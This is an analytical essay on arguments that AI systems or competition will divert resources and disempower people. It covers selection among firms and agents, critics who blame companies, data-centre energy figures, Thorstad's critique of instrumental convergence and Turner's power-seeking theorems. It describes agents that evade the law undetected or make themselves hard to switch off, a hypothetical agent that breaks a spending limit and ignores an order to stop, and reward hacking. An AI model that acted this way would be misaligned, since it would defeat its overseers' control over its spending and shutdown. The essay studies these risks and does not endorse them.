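O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that if an economy is not aligned with human wellbeing and sustainability, the AI systems that people develop in it are unlikely to be either. They cite research finding that humanity has already crossed seven of nine *planetary boundaries*, which are estimates of how far people can safely disturb the climate, fresh water and other natural systems.

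Their alternative to maximising is *satisficing*, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They use the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring marks what people need and whose outer ring marks what the planet can bear. To keep AI within the outer ring, they propose capping data centres' energy use or limiting computation through "compute budgets". They also propose Pigouvian taxes, which charge users for the environmental damage they cause.

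A cap suits this problem better than a tax, because a rich enough firm can pay the tax and carry on. A properly enforced cap holds the total down whatever firms are willing to pay. It also stops the rebound effect, and it doesn't require regulators to understand any AI system's goals.

But a cap on data centres wouldn't cover most of the mines and factories in Critch's story, so it would have to extend to the use of land, water and energy across the economy. Firms might also move to countries without a cap. O'Neill and colleagues want the world to govern AI as a commons, with authority shared among many bodies, but they don't explain how rival states would agree to this.

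They also claim that developing very capable AI in a growth-driven economy would train it to pursue exponential growth. That conclusion is hasty, because developers train models on text and particular tasks, and a model can do well on these without caring about GDP. Pueyo's version is better because the growth comes from which firms survive, whatever goals their software has.

### Selection among the machines themselves

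The same logic may apply to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents could easily meet all three. Companies use different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well. The agents don't need to reproduce, because developers also pass on traits when they reuse a successful training method.

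His other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others. Lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. They do this without malice or any wish to spread their genes.

Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent not to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra profitable options, so over time it tends to do better and competitors copy it. Similarly, a company is less likely to switch off an agent that is entangled in its daily operations. Such an agent lasts longer even if, unlike the machine in Tallinn's off-switch example, it never reasons about its own survival.

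Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself to play far better, but in a way that people find much harder to follow. Developers accepted the loss of transparency in exchange for better performance. This shows that competition can weaken a safety property, but it doesn't show that systems become more selfish. Hendrycks accepts that being useful to customers also helps a system spread.

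Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen extend the argument to the machines' physical parts and call the result *substrate-needs convergence*. They consider machines that can make and repair all their own components without people. Components and software vary, and those whose effects help them to last or be copied become more common. Making and running hardware requires different conditions from those living things need. Chip factories, for example, use heat and chemicals that would kill people, and machines don't need food or breathable air. Over a long time, the machines would therefore change their surroundings to suit hardware. Landry and Ellen think no control system could prevent this, because any such system could detect and correct only some of the machines' effects.

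That is a very strong claim. A thermostat can keep a room warm without identifying what cooled it, and machines that measured oxygen and temperature might keep both within safe limits without predicting every disturbance. Selection also favours whatever escapes the controls, much as some cancer cells escape the immune system. But many bodies keep cancer in check for a lifetime, so these escapes don't show that control must fail.

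### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people vote and choose what to buy, and because firms and states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. An economy that depends this much on people's work and spending can't ignore their needs for long without damaging itself.

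If AI replaces people in most of these roles, that protection weakens. Companies reduce human oversight to keep up with rivals that decide faster. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and it may have automated police that never refuse an order. Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its believers usually dies with them, but one that AI systems spread could outlast them.

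Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for looser rules and pay to shape public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people need because serving machines pays better. Absolute disempowerment is close to Price's warning, and it could happen while the overall economy was booming.

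The argument assumes that AI becomes better or cheaper at nearly all work, and that institutions look after people mainly because they need them. The second assumption is debatable. Many states support people who will never work again, though those people can usually vote and have relatives who pay taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. A war or financial crash that stopped chip production might halt the process halfway.

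### What replaces the goal

| Argument | What directs resources | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | Competition to produce more, faster | Automated firms can supply one another, and owners and regulators lose control of them |
| Pueyo | Selection for firms that grow | Technology has almost no limits and governments rarely interfere |
| O'Neill and colleagues | An economy organised around growth | AI takes on the economy's aims, and firms spend efficiency gains on expansion |
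| Hendrycks | Copying of the most successful agents | Selfish traits spread faster than developers can correct them |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer depend on people | AI replaces most human work, and institutions serve people mainly because they need them |
| Landry and Ellen | Survival and copying of machine parts | Machines maintain themselves, and no control system can correct the drift |

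In the single-agent argument, the goal is inside one machine. In most of these arguments, selection has a similar effect from outside, because whatever gathers resources becomes more common. Selection has no foresight, so it can't hold back for ten years to avoid alarming regulators, as a clever machine might. People should therefore have a better chance of seeing the trouble coming, although individual firms can still plan and lobby.

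People would also have to look for different warning signs. Testers try to catch a scheming machine by looking for deception or resistance to being switched off, but every machine in the production web might pass those tests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money they spend unsupervised. The price of food, housing and energy relative to ordinary incomes would measure the harm more directly. Wages could be misleading, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

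*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream of the technology, by guiding how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

Making each system obedient might not be enough. Suppose a company's board tells its automated manager to stop waiting for approval, because competitors don't wait. The manager obeys, and every other board gives the same order. All the boards might prefer a slower pace, but none dares to slow down alone, so obedient systems together produce a result that no owner wanted. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and to give the systems strong preferences against human extinction.

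Obedience would still help a lot. An honest and capable manager would warn the board that the company was helping to destroy the water supply, and would help the board negotiate a limit with competitors. If the manager kept the board happy while leading its members to their deaths, most people would call that a failure of obedience. With systems that really served their owners, the disaster would happen only if people carried on despite clear warnings. People have done that with climate change, but that danger is slower, and few of the people making the decisions expect it to kill them.

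### Owners, governments and designers

Critch's story doesn't really explain how people lose out, since they own the firms. An automated company could trade and reinvest like any other in the web and still deliver food when its shareholders asked for it. People are also the final buyers of most of what firms produce, which is largely why companies build factories.

Pueyo's answer is that firms that pay their owners will lose to firms that don't. How quickly they lose depends on how much they pay. Suppose two firms earn the same return on capital. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a share $c$ of its earnings on people. By the time the first has grown by a factor $G$, the second has grown by $G^{1-c}$, so its size relative to the first is

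$$G^{-c}.$$

If $c$ is 1%, the second firm is still 91% as big as the first when the first has grown 10,000-fold. It falls to half the first's size only when the first has grown by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, which is far more growth than the Earth could supply. But if $c$ is 50%, the second firm is half the size once the first has grown only fourfold. Competition therefore puts little pressure on firms to abandon people if people's needs are a tiny part of the economy, but much more while those needs are a large part, as they are now.

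This calculation leaves out theft, war and every handicap except paying people. Waiting for their approval may be a much bigger handicap. A firm that waits a day for it could lose most of its business to rivals that decide in seconds. So competition may push firms to stop consulting people long before it pushes them to stop feeding people. Owners who no longer understand or check their firms may then be unable to insist on being fed. Most people own few shares and would depend on the owners' generosity or on the state.

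Governments could tax the firms, redistribute the money and limit what the firms take from nature. Governments already do all of this for much weaker reasons than human survival. A few governments control a large part of the world economy, so an effective agreement might need only those few to sign.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the state, which would have power over people who live on its payments and would no longer need their taxes. They compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. That suggests governments should set the rules early, while they still depend on their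 citizens.

The selection argument faces a separate objection, which is that people design AI systems and choose which ones to copy. Breeders turned wolves into dogs that like people, and they did it by selection. The mathematics that Hendrycks relies on allows for this. The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

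Here $z$ is the trait, such as how often an agent breaks rules, and $w$ is how many successors the agent has. A bar marks an average. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive if rule-breakers have more successors. The second covers any change between an agent and its successors. Developers can make this term negative by retraining each new version to break fewer rules, so the argument holds only if selection outweighs their corrections.

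To take made-up numbers, suppose rule-breakers get 10% more copies in each generation than honest agents do, and developers then find and correct a share $d$ of them. The rule-breakers die out if

$$1.1(1-d) < 1,$$

which means that $d$ has to be above about 9%. Developers can miss nine in ten and still win.

But the share they catch may fall. Developers remove the clumsy cheats first, and the ones that remain are harder to spot. Hendrycks also expects that AI systems may one day produce new generations in minutes, leaving people no time to inspect most of them. And a company may not look very hard for cheating by its best-selling agent if customers never notice it.

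## The case that the goals belong to companies and governments

Some critics think that talk of machines' goals distracts people from the choices of companies and governments, such as a company's choice not to look hard for cheating by its best-selling agent. In their view, people rather than machines direct resources, since executives order the chips, investors pay for them and officials approve the power lines. If farmland or forests are damaged, those people are responsible, and familiar remedies such as regulation and competition law apply. These critics also think that talk of a machine's "own goals" can do harm by giving the people in charge something else to blame.

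### Ellul, Winner and runaway technology

Writers were arguing about whether technology escapes human direction long before anyone worried about superintelligence. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the best-known case that it does in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964). He wrote about *la technique*, meaning all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have developed rationally and made as efficient as possible. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) quotes Ellul's claim that technique has become autonomous and has made "an omnivorous world which obeys its own laws". Ellul thought technique had gained this autonomy at the expense of people's own.

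This harm can occur even if machines want nothing. If people always adopt the most efficient method, they may sign every order without really deciding anything. Individual choices then make little difference. A translated text in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* therefore calls for a general change in habits or values.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, used "autonomous technology" as a label for all claims of this kind and asked how much truth there was in them. He admitted the idea looks bizarre, but he found versions of it in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and many others. Some meant that technology was gradually remaking society, others that large technical systems seemed to grow by themselves or that individuals could no longer understand the equipment they depended on. Winner also discussed what he called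 "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, a power company that has built too large a plant may start persuading customers to use more electricity.

Winner's most troubling example is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer told the Nuremberg court, and later wrote in his memoirs, that modern technology was partly to blame for the scale of the Nazis' crimes. Winner rejected the excuse but was struck by how willingly people accepted it. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, objected to this whole way of thinking. He thought that describing people as captives of their weapons made it harder to identify the officials who ordered the weapons and to see how they kept control. "Men may be captives," he wrote, "but only of other men." Winner replied that such criticisms made a great deal of sense and that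 his own approach was one-sided, but he thought the usual ways of discussing politics missed something.

Melman's view is stronger where different decision-makers have used the same technology differently. France built its electricity system around nuclear reactors and Germany closed its reactors, although engineers in both countries knew how to run them. Ellul's view is stronger where refusing a technology would be a serious disadvantage. Heisenberg remarked that countries with no scientific tradition had to adopt modern technology because others had done so, which resembles the argument about competition among automated firms. Even then, governments can identify the competitors and change the rules.

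### Chiang's strawberry machine

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang applied this kind of criticism to AI in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News. The essay starts from a story that Elon Musk told a journalist about an AI whose job is to pick strawberries. The AI improves itself until it decides that the best way to raise output is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says that technology start-ups would like to behave the same way, growing exponentially and destroying their competitors until they have a monopoly.

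He then asks why anyone would expect a superintelligence to act this way. He argues that the concept is so poorly defined that a superintelligence could equally well be a kind genie or a mathematician who proves theorems nobody else can follow. He thinks technologists imagine a ruthless maximiser because they know so many companies that behave like one. He thinks they also assume that nobody could switch the machine off, just as very little regulation restrained internet companies as they grew.

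Chiang says the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. He used to find it odd that such a clever machine couldn't do what most adults can, until he realised that corporations don't do it either. He concedes that the people who run corporations presumably have insight, but he says capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He thinks the industry's fears are probably sincere, and he doesn't accuse it of inventing the danger to distract the public. He wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it. He finds it ironic that people want to give AI "friendly" goals after doing nothing to align Facebook's or Amazon's goals with the public good.

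In his reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts that companies and future AIs may resemble each other, because both pursue a target while ignoring most of what people value. But he argues that resemblance to something real is a strange reason to dismiss a danger. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. He adds that the concern about AI came from Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and from Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up, so the habits of billionaires can't explain its origin.

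Alexander is right that the origin of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. Chiang's own example also weakens his point about insight. As Alexander notes, Facebook's staff know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could also know what people value and not act on it, and Chiang gives no argument against the thesis.

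But much of Chiang's essay still holds if applied to today's companies. He later told the podcaster Ezra Klein that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, according to *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he asks how to stop AI from acting as "capital's willing executioners" when companies buy it to cut costs. An obedient AI would not help with that problem and might make it worse.

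### Hansson's figures

The physicist Johan Hansson connects the same complaint to the environment in *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, a 2026 opinion article in Physics World. He says that AI is about "a handful of people wanting to make enormous amounts of money", and thinks the Earth's limited resources should go to more important things. He writes that the solutions to climate change have been known for decades, but short-term profiteering prevents people from adopting them. He also fears losing control of AI itself, and compares the pursuit of human-level AI to a zebra creating an artificial lion that copies itself.

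Hansson says that AI already uses 5% of all US electricity and will use 15% by 2028, which would be over a quarter of what US households use. The first figure is about right for all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments, but too high for AI alone. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reports in *Energy demand from AI* that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, 45% of it in the United States. That comes to about 187 TWh, or between 4% and 5% of the country's electricity.

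His forecast looks high even for all data centres. The IEA expects their annual US consumption to rise by about 240 TWh between 2024 and 2030. That would bring it to roughly a tenth of the country's electricity two years after Hansson's date. His two numbers are also inconsistent. US households use a little over a third of the country's electricity, so 15% of the total would be about 40% of household use. A quarter of household use would be around 9% of the total, close to what the IEA's projection implies.

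He also says that a search with AI takes at least ten times as much energy as one without. That may once have been a fair estimate, but according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. But people are turning to heavier uses, such as generating video or having an agent work through a long task, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

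### What computing takes, and who decides

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand.

AI's share of data-centre electricity use is harder to estimate. The IEA reports that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Consumption by all data centres grew by about 70 TWh. If consumption by ordinary centres didn't fall, the AI-focused ones added at most about 70 TWh, so they used at most about 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025, or about 43% of the 2025 total. The estimate is imprecise because ordinary centres also run some AI and AI-focused ones do other work. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused centres to triple by 2030.

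Water use depends heavily on the cooling system and the local climate, but it also has a physical upper limit. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. If every data centre in the world had got rid of all its heat this way in 2025, they would have evaporated about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water, or about 0.02% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people draw each year from rivers, lakes and the ground. This calculation leaves out the water that power stations and chip factories use, and a cluster of data centres in a dry valley could still cause a serious shortage there.

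These quantities are small beside the damage Price had in mind. In the IEA's 2025 projection, data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, behind industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning. In its 2026 projection, their emissions reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the world electricity sector's total. The strain can be much greater locally. Nearly half of US data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters, and by 2027 a server rack the size of a large fridge could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

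In Britain, this leads to conflict over the grid. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed UK data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Companies may never build many of them, and developers often ask for larger connections than they need at first. But the country can't quickly connect them all, so somebody has to decide which projects go first and whether they go ahead of factories and housing. In the United States, some developers tired of waiting for the grid plan to build their own gas-fired power stations. Satellite images show that about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building.

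People make all the decisions about building and powering data centres. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026. They now spend more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. They can't pay for all their data centres out of their own funds, so investors and lenders also influence what gets built. Governments decide who pays for new power lines, and residents have begun to oppose projects near them. The IEA's projections for data centres' electricity use in 2035 range from about 700 TWh to over 1,700 TWh, depending largely on how fast people take up AI and how quickly suppliers can build. It also expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than any economic growth from AI. Anyone who wants data centres to use less power can already appeal to people with the authority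 to change it.

### The quarrel with *Nature*

Many critics conclude that public debate should focus on these companies and on the harm AI does now. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and sorted the problems, which affect individuals, society or the natural world, into 14 categories. They trace these problems to supply chains, market forces, regulation and the makeup of the companies' teams. They object that governments prioritized speculative catastrophes at events such as the UK's AI Safety Summit. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes a similar complaint, citing wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

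The journal *Nature* took this side in a June 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price and Matthew Connelly, a historian who was then director of CSER, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that it is absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once. They add that the two kinds of risk are connected. If addictive apps are damaging people's mental health, for example, every other threat becomes harder to deal with.

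Their main complaint is about risk management. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2023) turned this into a slogan in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He and Connelly use the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its rubber seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that level, a danger that could kill all eight billion people would kill 800 on average. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* couldn't have had the evidence to rule out the danger to that standard.

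This is a good reply to anyone who wants the discussion to stop, but it is much less useful for deciding how to divide money and attention between present and future harms, because the same slogan would apply to any imagined disaster big enough. Price also warns that people with something to lose may disparage experts who bring bad news, but some of the people giving this warning could benefit from it. Hansson notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI while his company was openly trying to build human-level AI. A warning that benefits a company can still be true, so readers have to judge the argument for themselves.

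Price and Connelly don't address whose goals are at work. They didn't need to, because *Nature* was objecting to the topic. Much of what the critics want would help whether the goals belong to machines or to companies and governments. A government that can inspect a company's data centres and demand its records is better placed to catch both a greedy company and a machine that has escaped the company's control.

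### What a firm needs from people

Another problem with treating the dangerous machine as a description of companies is that companies depend on people who can resist them. Suppose the directors of a strawberry company decide to plough up a nature reserve. They need drivers, accountants and lawyers, any of whom may refuse or go to the newspapers, and customers, who can stop buying. A court can freeze the company's bank account, and the police can arrest the directors. The directors also need food and air themselves. These checks often fail, and companies have done enormous damage despite them, but they help explain why no company, however single-minded its managers, has covered the Earth in strawberries.

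A machine that could run its own factories and power stations might face none of these checks. It would have no staff to refuse an order and no need to sell anything, and the threat of prison would not deter it. If Chiang is right that companies behave badly despite these checks, his comparison is a reason to worry more about a machine without them.

For now, though, AI systems depend on people even more than companies do. They need chips, and the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. They also need people to build power lines and replace broken parts. Tallinn's self-sustaining AI would have to manage without any of this help, and until something like it exists, the critics are largely right about who controls the supply of resources.

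### A case that would separate the views

Companies buy electricity on purpose, so we can't tell from total electricity use whether machines have begun to direct resources for themselves. Stronger evidence would be a case where resources went somewhere no owner or user wanted them to go.

A shipping company might use an AI agent to plan its routes and find that the agent has rented thousands of extra servers. If the managers had told it to spend whatever it needed, the goal was theirs. If they disliked the expense but approved it because their rivals were doing the same, competition is the better explanation. But if the agent broke a spending limit to find slightly better routes, the managers wanted good routes but not the servers. A critic of companies would call this last case negligence, and Russell would call it a badly specified objective. They could both be right, since the managers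 should have supervised the agent more closely and the agent still put resources where nobody wanted them.

The company's choice would be a weaker explanation if the servers were doing work unrelated to shipping, and weaker still if the agent kept renting them after the managers had told it to stop. Investigators would first have to rule out a hacker, an ordinary software fault and an employee mining cryptocurrency. They would need the agent's instructions and records, and would want to know what the managers did when they found out. The company's own goals are probably enough to explain the case if the managers kept the profits and changed nothing, but managers who shut the agent down at once, at real cost to the business, probably never wanted what it was doing.

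The company would still be responsible in such a case, just as people who let a dangerous dog run loose are responsible if it bites someone, even though they never wanted it to. But the case would show that identifying the owners and changing what they want is not always enough. The company might be tempted to blame the agent for something its managers had quietly allowed, as Speer blamed technology, or to hide a real loss of control from its customers. So someone outside the company should examine any report that an AI system has used resources without permission.

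## The case that having goals does not mean seizing resources

An AI agent that kept renting servers after its managers told it to stop would be behaving as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Several philosophers accept their point that resources are useful for many goals, but doubt that machines will therefore seize what people need. Nearly everyone could use more money, but most people never steal it. These critics ask what else would have to be true of a machine before it took what people need, and why anyone should expect such machines.

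### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the usual argument into three claims, each much stronger than the one before:

1. *Goal realization*: some things, such as resources, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently and disastrously lose control of their future.

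Bostrom defines instrumental convergence in a single sentence that moves from goal realization to goal pursuit. Thorstad notes that several later writers define the thesis as goal realization, then assume or argue that goal pursuit follows. But the fear of disaster depends on catastrophic goal pursuit.

Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money, in that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but far fewer people pursue money at great expense to others than pursue it in this way. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't want to.

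The example shows that we can't predict what an agent will do just from what would be useful to it. But Thorstad then asks too much of the other side when he says they must show that machines would be "utterly unconcerned" with the consequences of taking power. In the furniture model, the machine was far from unconcerned, since it valued a field left to people 99% as much as a field of timber, but it still took every field. A machine's choice depends on whether its other values outweigh what it would gain, and a machine that could take over the world would have much more to gain than a bank robber.

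He also asks the argument to show that a wide range of agents would seek power, when one might be enough to cause the harm. The version he examines comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find aligned ones much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. Carlsmith then claims only that *some* of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways. As an invented example, if 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.1% chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63% ($1-0.999^{1000}$). That figure is too high if many of the systems are copies of one model, because copies tend to behave alike. The other systems might also help people stop the one that tried.

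### How misaligned is misaligned enough

One of the most common informal arguments is that people will soon deploy misaligned agents, and that such agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

He suggests two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent gives far too little weight to people losing control. In *rapid swamping*, an agent may give this considerable weight, but it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss. For example, a machine might regard the end of humanity as exactly as bad as the loss of a trillion sofas. It would then give humanity's survival a lot of weight, but would still accept the end of humanity if that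 let it make ten trillion sofas.

Developers could produce agents like this by accident. They might reward the wrong thing. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent might also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as it could, and it then deforested new environments where trees were scarcer. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen and that developers may not notice them, but he doubts that they will grow into anything like catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping.

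Thorstad's main reason is that language models understand instructions. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives every living person tumours to run more trials. Thorstad tried the case on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He thinks crude misreadings are a danger mainly for systems whose designers have to write each goal as a simple formula. He also says that the known cases of goals failing in new environments often involve very simple systems, and that a model with broad training is less likely to make such mistakes.

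This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will do something terrible because it takes an instruction literally, but a much weaker answer to the fear that it will understand what people want and do something else. Con artists understand trust better than most people and exploit it, and the orthogonality thesis allows for machines that similarly understand human values without sharing them.

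GPT-4o showed understanding and also said that it would refuse. But it had nothing to gain by agreeing, and Thorstad had named the harm in his question, whereas in Russell's story about the oceans nobody mentions oxygen until it is gone. The chatbots Soares describes gave sound advice about users with psychosis but didn't follow it, which is a reason not to infer what a model will do from what it says in a short conversation. Thorstad's test is some evidence that models won't misread us as badly as Russell feared, but it is hardly any evidence about how a model would behave halfway through a long task if it had much to gain from a harmful approach.

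### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The informal arguments that agents seek power have left many people unconvinced, so some researchers have tried to prove it mathematically. Most of the later theorems build on a result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021).

They model the world as a *Markov decision process*, which works like a board game. The agent's actions move it among a finite set of states, sometimes with an element of chance. A *reward function* $R$ gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible. The discounted total this policy collects starting from state $s$ is $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.

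Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging how well an agent could do from a state over many possible reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_R$ means the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of $1/2$, the average of one random number. If the agent can move in one step to any of $k$ such states, it will pick the best, and the best of $k$ random numbers averages $k/(k+1)$. So a state that leads to two of them has a power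 of $2/3$, and a state that leads to nine has a power of $9/10$.

Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* includes a small case that shows why most goals favour keeping options open. An agent can eat candy for ever, or it can wait, and then choose between chocolate for ever and a hug for ever. If it cares mostly about the distant future, only the final outcome matters to it. With random rewards, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and two of them lie behind waiting, so waiting is the right choice with probability $2/3$. More generally, if one option leads to a single outcome and the other to a choice among $k$, the best outcome lies behind the second option with probability

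$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

That is 90% when $k$ is 9 and 99% when $k$ is 99. An agent that cared only about the next step would have no such preference, because the candy and the moment of waiting are equally likely to be the better option.

The assumption of random rewards looks arbitrary, so the theorem replaces it with counting. Take any reward function, such as 5 for candy, 3 for chocolate and 1 for a hug. These three numbers can go with the three outcomes in six ways. Candy gets the 5 in two of them, and chocolate or the hug gets it in the other four. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever numbers one starts with, at least as many relabellings favour it as oppose it:

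$$\big|\{R' : \text{waiting is better}\}\big| \;\ge\; \big|\{R' : \text{candy is better}\}\big|$$

Here $R'$ runs over all the relabellings of $R$, and the bars mean "the number of". The proof uses the fact that whenever candy is best, swapping its reward with chocolate's makes waiting best. Each relabelling that favours candy therefore has its own partner that favours waiting, so the relabellings that favour candy can never outnumber those that favour waiting.

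The full theorem extends this to much larger worlds. Suppose everything the agent could do after one action has a matching copy among its options after another, as when the actions lead to two rooms that are identical except that one allows an extra move. If the agent has no other way into either region, then at least as many relabellings favour the action with more options as favour the other, whatever the discount rate. For agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, a weaker condition is enough, and the candy case meets it. Such agents tend to end up wherever there are more long-run outcomes. Models usually represent being switched off as one state that the agent never leaves, so most relabellings favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open.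 Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them do not resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues also prove that more power isn't always better. In one of their examples, one action keeps three final outcomes open, while another keeps only two of them. The first action gives the agent more power ($3/4$ against $2/3$), but it is the right choice for only a third of reward functions. If the agent's reward is highest at one of the two shared outcomes, the second action gets it there more directly. Turner makes a similar point about shoppers, who earn money to spend it, not to pile it up forever.

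The theorem doesn't cover taking resources from others. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues "conjecture" that optimal agents who care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. But they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why such agents would disempower others, and that they haven't proved that a superintelligence will seek power.

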